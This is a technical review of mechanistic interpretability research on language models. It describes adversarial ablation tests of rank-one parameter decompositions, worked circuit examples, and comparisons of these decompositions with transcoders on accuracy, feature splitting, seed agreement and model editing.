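The adversary is an optimiser that works against the explanation. For a batch of text, it runs as follows:

1. Record the original network's output probabilities and the causal importance $g_c$ of every part.
2. Give each part a number $r_c$ between 0 and 1, which sets its mask somewhere between $g_c$ and 1.
3. Run the network with the masked weights and compute the KL divergence from the original output.
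4. Compute how the divergence depends on each $r_c$, and move every $r_c$ a small step in the direction that increases it.
5. Reset any $r_c$ below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times.

Step 5 keeps each mask in its allowed range. If $r_c = 0.95$ and the gradient step adds 0.1, step 5 lowers the result from 1.05 to 1. The adversary controls the remainder's mask in the same way.

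A long search on every training batch would take too much compute, so training uses a persistent adversary. It stores a separate $r_c$ for every part at each of the 512 token positions in each of the 64 texts in a batch, about 1.3 billion numbers. When the next batch arrives, the search takes three more steps from the values it reached on the last one. The text at each position has changed, so masks that were damaging only because of one text are unlikely to stay damaging.

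The parts and the adversary train together, so the adversary could get stuck at values that no small step improves. A low adversarial loss would then mean very little. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start a fresh adversary on every batch and let it take more steps. The adversary must also use the same $r_c$ for all the texts in the batch because of interference.

Training against an adversary also helps with ordinary removals. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition with the same settings but no adversary, and it predicted text much worse when they removed the unimportant parts almost completely.

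### The princess and her crown

The clearest demonstration uses the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the 67-million-weight model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The model uses hundreds of rank-one parts on a typical prompt, but many matter only for other predictions, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the ones that matter for predicting "her".

They kept the decomposition fixed and adjusted only the causal importances, starting from the importance predictor's values for this prompt. The loss was $-\ln p(\text{her})$ plus a penalty on the importances. In one version, they used the importances as masks, which removes everything else. In the other, half of the prediction loss came from random masks and half from adversarial ones. They then tested both graphs under all three kinds of removal, with four adversarial steps, and made a similar large graph for "The prince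 lost his crown."

| Graph | Parts | Whole network | Everything else removed | Random removal | Adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", small | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her", large | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", large | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The small graph looks excellent under the first two tests. Its six parts form two pathways that are easy to describe. Four parts carry the information that a princess is female. Two in the layer 0 MLP process "princess", one in the layer 3 value matrix picks up the result, and one in the layer 3 output matrix writes it at "lost". The other two parts, in the layer 2 MLP, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

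Both pathways seem to be real. They correspond almost exactly to the strongest connections in the 150-part graph, and deleting the layer 3 output part from the whole network changes its top prediction to "his". The six parts also work on "The lady lost her crown", giving "her" a probability of 0.895 when everything else is removed. But that probability falls to 0.275 under random removal, so the explanation is less reliable on the new prompt even when no adversary chooses which parts to remove.

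The small graph doesn't show how the information gets from "princess" to "lost". It contains no query or key parts, so every attention score in layer 3 is zero and the heads attend equally to all available tokens. The graph can still move the right information because it keeps the value part only at "princess". Drori's pronoun circuit had the same gap. In the large graph, a key part that is important on almost every token helps direct attention to the previous word.

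The small graph also leaves out the competition between predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that other pathways promote other words, and the six parts are not enough to suppress them. Removing everything else removes those pathways too, so they no longer need to be suppressed. An adversary can restore them without the parts that normally suppress them, and the prediction "her" then almost disappears.

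The two graphs differ in size partly because the penalty on importances was about 11 times as high for the small one. A lower penalty would probably have kept more than six parts. But the gap under adversarial removal is too large for the penalty to explain fully, and a 14-part graph found with random removals also fell below 0.0005.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that small graphs often score better than the network itself, and they treat this as a further sign of unfaithfulness. By that standard the large graph is worse, since it gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when run alone. The loss encourages this because it rewards any increase in the probability of "her", even above the network's own 0.586. To reproduce the network's uncertainty, a graph would also need the parts that promote other words. Matching the network's whole output distribution at "lost" would require those parts, but they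 describe this alternative without using it here.

The 0.443 is better than it looks next to 1.000. An adversary could bring the probability back to about 0.586 by restoring nearly all the removed parts, so no graph could do much better than that in the worst case. The large graph still falls short of this level, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that it doesn't capture all the relevant computation. Passing the stricter test also required a larger graph, and they have yet to explain most of its 150 parts.

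The prince graph shares 95 of the princess graph's 150 parts at the same token positions, including the ones that respond to "lost", which gives some idea of how much carries over between similar sentences. A six-part graph for the prince makes the network predict "his" even on the princess prompt, which suggests that the network defaults to "his" unless something indicates a woman. That graph isn't robust either, so the deletion in the whole network, which also turned "her" into "his", is better evidence for this default.

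### Closing an angled bracket

On the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Using the same two methods, Bushnaq and colleagues found a 158-part graph and a 14-part graph. The 14-part graph predicts ">" correctly with everything else removed but fails completely under adversarial removal. Its penalty was only twice the larger graph's, so the settings are less likely to explain the difference in size.

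This example also includes a useful check against the original network. Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the layer 1 attention output parts at "v", the last token before the prediction:

| Where they deleted the layer 1 parts | Probability of ">" afterwards |
|---|---|
| The whole network | 0.015 |
| The 158-part graph, with adversarial removal of the rest | 0.021 |
| The 158-part graph, with everything else removed | about 1.000 |

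These parts are essential in the whole network. They help carry information about the open bracket to "v", and some of that information then helps a layer 2 query match an opening delimiter. Adversarial removal gives nearly the same result as deleting these parts from the whole network, but removing everything else makes the layer 1 parts look irrelevant. This agreement is stronger evidence for the adversarial test than a low score alone, because deleting a few parts from an otherwise intact network involves no search for unusual masks.

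Not every part of the longer graph does bracket matching, though. One layer 3 attention output part seems to act as a constant that sets the usual size of later activations. Deleting it destroys the prediction, while deleting the other layer 3 attention output parts in the graph only lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.498. A list of everything the prediction depends on will include parts like this constant, which reveal little about how the model closes brackets.

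### Robustness of the whole decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran a fresh adversary on the full decomposition, using 128 texts of 512 tokens each:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the network |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, the divergence under random masks is about 0.24. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give about 8, which is 10.8 minus the network's cross-entropy of 2.71, used here as a rough measure of its uncertainty. After 20 steps, the masked network still produces text that makes some sense. After 160 steps, it is far worse than uniform guessing, so it gives almost no probability to words that are likely under the original network.

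Training against an adversary did not eliminate the combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal breaks the model. The persistent adversary's final training loss was 0.57, well below the 0.83 that a fresh adversary reaches in 20 steps, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because each training step masks only a random subset of the matrices.

The table also shows that the result depends on how long the search runs, so a decomposition can't simply pass or fail this test. This decomposition looks much better after 20 steps than after 320. Finding a damaging combination proves that one exists, but a search that finds none may have stopped too early. Bushnaq and colleagues call their search method relatively primitive, so a better one could find worse combinations in this decomposition. They also think that much more robust decompositions are possible.

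### How much robustness to demand

Full robustness would probably be the wrong goal. As in the earlier example of 1,000 inactive circuits, an unrestricted adversary can keep the interference of one sign and remove the rest, which would condemn even a sound explanation. A case with four inactive circuits and three inputs shows how much this depends on tailoring the masks to each input:

| Inactive circuit | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
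|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| D | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the adversary can choose a new mask for each input, it can keep A and B on the first, A and C on the second, and A and D on the third, shifting the score by 0.2 each time.

To fix this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use one mask for a whole batch. In the example, keeping A and B on every input shifts the score by 0.2 on the first input and leaves it unchanged on the other two. Keeping only A shifts it by 0.1 on each input. The largest possible average squared shift is a third of what it was with separate masks.

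A mask shared across inputs still exposes faults that recur across many of them. Suppose one part always raises the score for "his" by 2 and another always lowers it by 2. Removing the second part raises the score by 2 on every input, so a single shared mask does as much damage as a separate mask for each input. Sharing the mask does weaken attacks that depend on chance interference.

How well this works depends on the batch size. The evaluation adversary can adjust at least 38,912 numbers on 128 texts containing 65,536 tokens, so it may still be able to fit some of the interference in those particular texts. One could check by applying its masks to new texts, and if the damage persisted, the fault would be systematic.

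Because a single prompt has no batch to share a mask with, Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary control only the parts that the importance predictor had marked as important on that prompt for the princess and bracket graphs. The other parts got random masks. This prevents the adversary from manipulating thousands of inactive circuits, but it also means that only random removal can reveal when the predictor has wrongly marked a part as unimportant. Interference among the remaining parts could also account for some of the small graphs' collapse, though the layer 1 deletion in the bracket example suggests that it isn't the main cause.

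Bushnaq and colleagues propose deciding how much robustness is enough by the practical standard described earlier, which is based on the removals people are likely to make. This standard is reasonable when someone chooses edits by subject, but less reassuring when an optimiser chooses them, because an optimiser can search out rare combinations that nobody would find by accident.

The standard also doesn't settle whether explanations of single inputs can be combined into broader ones, though allowing this was a main reason for the strict condition. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for it. They suggest directing the search towards sums of the parts that matter on other texts in the batch. This would fit the purpose better, because combining explanations restores those parts.

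In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead define the worst case over all values that the network could give the removed units together on some input in a continuous range. Software for verifying neural networks then proves that none of these values changes the circuit's output by more than a set tolerance. Gradient search can't give this guarantee. They demonstrate the method on standard image models from the verification literature, not on language models. Because all the replacement values come from one input, the test can't arbitrarily keep positive interference and discard negative interference.

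The drawback of Hadad and colleagues' test is that it can't separate parts that always cancel. One of their examples combines several units by exclusive-or. One unit copies the input $x_2$ and two others copy $x_1$, so the copies of $x_1$ cancel and the output is $x_2$. A circuit containing only the first unit passes the test, because the other two still match when their values come from another input. Under the strict condition, both copies of $x_1$ are important, because removing just one changes the output. Hadad and colleagues prefer the smaller circuit. It describes well what the network computes, but someone who wanted to edit one of the copies would need to know about the other.

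### Whether other circuits have the same fault

In the post announcing their results, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that the findings cast some doubt on circuits found by most other methods. The paper argues that the problem probably affects any method that selects parts with masks and never tests them against an adversary, which would include the methods used in much of the circuit literature.

Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing everything outside it at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and Gao and colleagues both do this. Li and Subramani list alternatives to zeroing that change what replaces a removed unit, but none involves searching for the most damaging set of units to remove.

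Some recent work tests combinations of parts inside the circuit. For circuits small enough to check exhaustively, Senthil Kumar tried every subset of the connections to see whether a smaller circuit would suffice. On indirect object identification, a smaller one sufficed in five of seven cases. In the median circuit for this task, only 15 percent of the connections mattered when removed alone, yet removing them all lowered accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 for an equal number of random connections. This is good evidence that testing parts one at a time misses a lot, but it doesn't show the effect of restoring only some of the connections outside the circuit.

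There is much less evidence that other circuits are actually wrong. The adversarial results come from three prompts in one small model, and the parts come from a single decomposition. A search that can choose new importances for each prompt has more freedom than one that must use the same mask for a whole task. Methods that rank units by attribution don't optimise the final set, so they have less opportunity to find combinations that happen to cancel. The doubt is therefore most serious for learned masks, where Drori found similar faults without using an adversary.

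Neurons would also be harder to test this way because, unlike Bushnaq and colleagues' rank-one parts, they were not trained to withstand partial removal. A neuron circuit might collapse because two neurons outside it supply constants that offset each other, even if the circuit correctly describes everything that varies between prompts. Switching each outside neuron between its real value and its average would avoid this problem. A task with hundreds of prompts would also allow one mask for all of them. If that mask caused a collapse on new prompts too, it would be hard to dismiss the collapse as interference.

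## Comparing decompositions of the same network

Removing parts tests one explanation at a time. Another way to judge a method is to decompose the same network in several ways and compare the results. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with their 67-million-weight model. They trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on its four MLPs and compared them with their own rank-one parts. Since they built one of the methods they compared, how they counted and trained matters a good deal.

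### What counts as one part

A good decomposition reproduces the network with few active parts, but the size of a part varies by method. In this model, a per-layer transcoder latent has a read vector and a write vector of 768 numbers each. A cross-layer latent in the first layer has four write vectors. A rank-one part of an MLP matrix has 3,840 numbers, and each MLP has two matrices.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used three counts. Here is how they would come out if each transcoder layer had 16 active latents and each matrix had 16 active parts:

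| Count | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | Rank-one parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per layer or matrix | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Units contributing to one MLP's output | 16 | 40 on average | 32 |
| Numbers in the active units, per MLP | 24,576 | 43,008 on average | 122,880 |

None of the three counts includes the computation needed to choose which parts to use. A transcoder latent's own read vector determines when it is active, but a separate predictor, much larger than the model, selects the rank-one parts using the whole text. Selecting parts with more information can reduce the number needed, so all three counts probably favour the rank-one parts.

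### Accuracy at equal sparsity

The researchers replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the cross-entropy rose. With each method trained in its usual way, the rank-one parts raised it less at equal sparsity, whichever count of sparsity they used.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is biased. They trained the rank-one parts to match the network's final output, which is close to what the test measures, but trained the transcoders to match each layer's output. A transcoder therefore uses some of its capacity on details that have no effect on later layers.

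The transcoders were also trained on less text, 500 million tokens compared with about 13 billion for the main decomposition (400,000 steps, each with 64 texts of 512 tokens). This gap is large enough to affect the comparison if the transcoders were still improving when their training ended, though they may have stopped improving by then.

When the researchers retrained the transcoders to match the final output, the rank-one parts lost their lead. The best per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents raised cross-entropy by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the rank-one parts in the same test.

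### Replacing one layer or all of them

Training on the final output raises the question of what input a transcoder should receive when other transcoders have replaced the earlier MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues tried three protocols. With clean inputs, every transcoder receives the activations from the original network's run. With propagated errors, it receives the altered activations, including earlier transcoders' errors. The third protocol replaces only one MLP at a time.

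A perfect copy of each MLP would do equally well under all three. The per-layer transcoders did not:

| Trained for | Rise in cross-entropy under the same protocol | Rise under a different protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with propagated errors |
| Propagated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |

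Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern, and changing the protocol generally made the damage 3 to 20 times worse. The rank-one parts stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 under every protocol.

The researchers attribute this to the transcoders learning to compensate for one another. Suppose the first MLP outputs 10 and the second doubles it to 20, but the first transcoder outputs only 9. If the second transcoder trains on that 9, it can learn to multiply by about 2.22 and still produce 20. Given the correct input of 10, it would output 22.2. The pair reproduces the network's output, but the second transcoder multiplies by a different number than the second MLP does.

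This explanation fits the transcoders trained with propagated errors. Those trained on clean inputs could fail simply because their training inputs contained no errors. That would still mean they copy the MLP only over a narrow range of inputs, but not that they correct each other's errors. The results also don't show that ordinary transcoders correct each other's errors, since layer-by-layer training doesn't reward it.

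The rank-one parts are stable partly because their training masks random subsets of the matrices, which resembles all three protocols. Their stability is also a little strange, because replacing one MLP should do much less damage than replacing four, yet the reported range is narrow. In the earlier test on all 24 matrices, moreover, keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raised the cross-entropy by just 0.23. The two evaluations probably differ in some other way, so the contrast with 2.9 is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

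### Feature splitting

A method with more capacity may replace one general part with several narrow ones, an effect researchers call feature splitting. A small transcoder might have one latent for opening brackets, while a larger one has separate latents for opening brackets in code, equations and ordinary prose. The narrow latents can fit the data better even if the network has a single mechanism for all three.

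Rank-one parts should be hard to split because the output has to stay correct when the unimportant parts are only partly removed. Suppose a matrix copies a plane unchanged, which takes two parts. A method could instead use ten parts, each copying one of ten directions spaced 18 degrees apart, and mark only one as important on each input. For an input along one of these directions, the matching part alone gives the right output. But with the other nine at half strength, the output is three times too long, and the remainder can correct this only at one setting of its mask.

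Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original 38,912 parts. The number of parts in use, meaning those active at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Sparsity and accuracy also hardly changed. By contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them.

The larger transcoders could have learned new features, so the researchers also compared write vectors across sizes. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0 percent of latents had more than one match in the larger one. The figure was 2.7 percent between the smallest and largest rank-one decompositions.

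The steady number of parts in use is better evidence than the 2.7 percent, because rank-one parts from different runs often resemble each other only weakly, and a part with no match can't have several. The larger transcoder also had about eight times as many latents to match.

The experiment varied capacity but not the penalties on using parts, which also affect how finely a mechanism is divided. However, Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed, across extensive searches over settings.

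### Finding the intruder

The odd-one-out test described earlier, called intruder detection, measures how coherent the parts are. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

On the 67-million-weight model, the rank-one parts performed about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer once Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1, and they outperformed transcoders trained on the final output. The threshold is defensible because dropping the parts below it raises the cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95. But transcoder latents also have weak activations, so a similar filter might have raised the transcoders' scores.

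Cao and colleagues ran a version of this test on single matrices from three larger models, with 200 parts per method and ten trials per part:

| Model | Their own method | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 60% | 22% |

VPD still performed poorly in the two larger models when Cao and colleagues ignored small importances. But they used the same learning rate and penalty weights for VPD in all three models, although it usually needs separate tuning for each. Automatically adjusting the sparsity penalty did not change the conclusion. The test is therefore good evidence that VPD doesn't transfer easily to single matrices in larger models, but weaker evidence about how well it could perform if well tuned.

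Intruder detection also tests only when a part is active, not what it does. Olah's latent for a repeated input would pass easily, although the layer had no separate mechanism for that input. Cao and colleagues therefore tested whether the information a part writes matches the contexts in which it is active. They used a separately trained sparse autoencoder to find the output feature that each part affected most. A language model then rated, from 1 to 3, how similar the passages where the part was active were to those where the feature was active. On Qwen, the average rating exceeded that of random pairings by 0.61 points for their own parts, 0.64 for the transcoder's and only 0.17 for VPD's.

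### Agreement between random seeds

If a network has one correct set of parts, a good method should find roughly the same set from any random starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with five seeds. For every part in one run, they found the most similar part in another, then averaged these best cosine similarities:

| What they compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
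| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Read vectors of rank-one parts | 0.52 |
| Write vectors of rank-one parts | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Whole rank-one parts | 0.28 |
| Read or write vectors before training | 0.13 |

The score for whole parts is lower because both vectors have to match. If all the vectors have length one, the similarity between $uv^\top$ and $u'v'^\top$ is

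$$(u \cdot u')\,(v \cdot v'),$$

so two parts whose read and write vectors each match at 0.5 have an overall similarity of only 0.25.

An average score of 0.5 could mean that every part recurs approximately, or that about 43 percent recur exactly and the rest match no better than untrained vectors. In the second case, the recurring parts would be good candidates for real mechanisms and worth identifying.

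Ordinary transcoders clearly do better on this test, probably because matching every layer's activations leaves fewer equally good solutions than matching only the final output. This doesn't make them more faithful, since a method can make the same mistake with every seed. The result seems to depend on size. The transcoders in this test had about 4,000 latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million latents each on Gemma, and only about 2 percent of latents had a close match between the two.

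Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give seed agreement. They suggest that a network may have many equally good, mechanistically faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than consistency. That may be right, but low agreement makes it harder to describe any particular part as something the network contains.

### Several circuits for one task

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations. They might describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, two circuits from the same search can be incompatible, but a transcoder graph and a set of rank-one parts need not be, because they simplify the network differently.

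Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different circuits that perform the same task. They first found a circuit for indirect object identification by learning a mask over roughly 32,500 connections between attention heads and MLPs. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from that circuit.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both gave the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as random sets of those sizes would share. Deleting either circuit from the full network reduced accuracy to about 46 percent, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. Further searches produced 20 circuits, and one search found a circuit with just three connections. When any one of those three was forbidden, the search still found another good circuit.

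Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 normally performs the task through several distinct mechanisms that share few connections. Their test may instead be too easy, because it sets removed connections to zero and counts an answer as right if the correct name is merely more likely than the other name. Drori used a similar combination of learned masks and zeros and found circuits for a nonsense task.

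Their results are also weak evidence that the circuits may work only when the rest of the network is absent. Deleting the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet the model fails. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works alone but not alongside the rest of the network, in which case it would fail the strict condition.

Interventions can sometimes distinguish between explanations that reproduce the same output. In a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two nodes copy the input, and the output is on if either node is on. Each node alone therefore reproduces the output. But when the input is off, manually switching on either node turns the output on, and only an explanation that includes both nodes predicts this. If no such test has been run, the paper recommends reporting that either pathway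 is sufficient.

In language models, non-overlapping sets of neurons that can each change the answer may be more common when the model favors the right answer by only a small margin. Yavuz found such sets on 13 of the 15 questions with a small margin and on 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and larger margins after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

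Part of the effect also seems to be disruption, since copying in the neurons' activations from an unrelated question typically removed 85 to 92 percent of the right answer's lead. Two sets of neurons that can each disrupt an answer are much weaker evidence of two mechanisms than two sets that can each produce it.

The circuits found also vary with choices in the analysis. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work in which different prompt templates for indirect object identification gave systematically different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analysis choices together and concluded that circuit-level evidence is not robust to reasonable changes in them.

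### Editing as a test of prediction

If an explanation is right about what a part does, it should predict the effect of changing that part. The emoticon edit by Bushnaq and colleagues, described earlier, is a test of this kind. The part they changed is one of six in its matrix that are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon. If $uv^\top$ is the part and $\hat{o}$ is the direction that raises the score of the letter "o", the new matrix is

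$$W' = W - u v^\top - \alpha\,\hat{o}\,v^\top.$$

The minus sign before $\alpha$ is there because $v \cdot x$ is negative on emoticons. For example, with $\alpha = 3$ and $v \cdot x = -2$, the last term adds $6\hat{o}$ to the output.

The explanation predicts that "o" should become likely after the start of an emoticon and that little else should change. The first prediction held. To test the second, the researchers measured the KL divergence from the original model on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon, and on tokens throughout the dataset where the part was unimportant.

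The researchers compared the edit with low-rank adapters, small trainable additions to the same matrix, which they trained to predict "o" in the right places without affecting the surrounding text. Adapters trained on ten examples had smaller side effects on nearby tokens than the hand edit did, but not across the dataset. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures. But the adapters benefited somewhat from the decomposition, because every training example was centred on a token where the chosen part was important.

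An adapter can edit a model well without explaining anything. Its success therefore doesn't count against the explanation, but it does show that a clean edit is limited evidence of understanding. This edit also discards the part's original write vector, so its success supports the claim about when the part is active, but not any claim about what the part originally wrote. Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap of "np" and "pd" was a more demanding test because it reused the original write vectors.

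The emoticon example was also hand-picked. Cao and colleagues instead sampled 50 target features at random and removed the parts with the largest estimated effect on each one. In all three models, removing VPD's parts produced changes no more concentrated on the target than removing random parts did. Compared with removing random parts, the changes were 2.7 to 6.7 times more concentrated with Cao and colleagues' own parts and 2.5 to 4.3 times more concentrated with the transcoder's.

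In one edit, Yan and colleagues used the read vector of a single sparse rank-one part to raise the score of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216 after the prompt "The opposite of up is". The average KL divergence on seven unrelated prompts was 0.00004. For a similar change in score, the edit had smaller side effects than editing with a random part or a low-rank adapter. An edit built directly from the prompt's own activations did even better and required no decomposition.

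### Tests by other groups

Nobody outside Bushnaq's group appears to have repeated the comparison on the 67-million-weight model. The closest tests come from researchers who built competing methods, and each group's own method did best on most of the measures that group used.

Yan and colleagues compared circuits only between replacements whose cross-entropies were within 0.001 of each other. On one matrix from GPT-2 Small, VPD with its original objective never reached a matching cross-entropy, even after 1.6 billion tokens. VPD is designed to match the model's final output under many different removals, so it may be at a disadvantage when the test requires one very accurate replacement. Even so, the result makes it hard to tell how well VPD's parts would perform as task circuits in models other than the one its developers studied.

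Different methods give partly consistent results on a better-known circuit, the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 of the model's attention and MLP matrices with their own method, then looked for the steps that earlier researchers had assigned to particular attention heads. They found parts that respond to repeated names, and a query–key pair in a later head that directs attention to the repeated name. Deleting that pair from the weights largely removed this attention pattern. Because Cao and colleagues knew which heads to examine, they confirmed known steps but did not discover the circuit independently.

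Comparisons with neurons are rarer. Yan and colleagues compared their fully decomposed and fine-tuned GPT-2 with the MLP neurons of a weight-sparse model they had trained from scratch. The two gave similar circuits on two of the four tasks. On the other two, deleting the selected neurons barely reduced the sparse model's performance or even improved it. But the sparse model was a different network from GPT-2 and had completed only 58 percent of its planned training. About 32 percent of its weights were also nonzero, compared with about 0.1 percent in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

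A direct comparison would rank the 67-million-weight model's 3,072 neurons per layer alongside its transcoder latents and rank-one parts. Including the neurons would take little compute because they need no training, and neurons were competitive with transcoders in Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests on late layers of Gemma.
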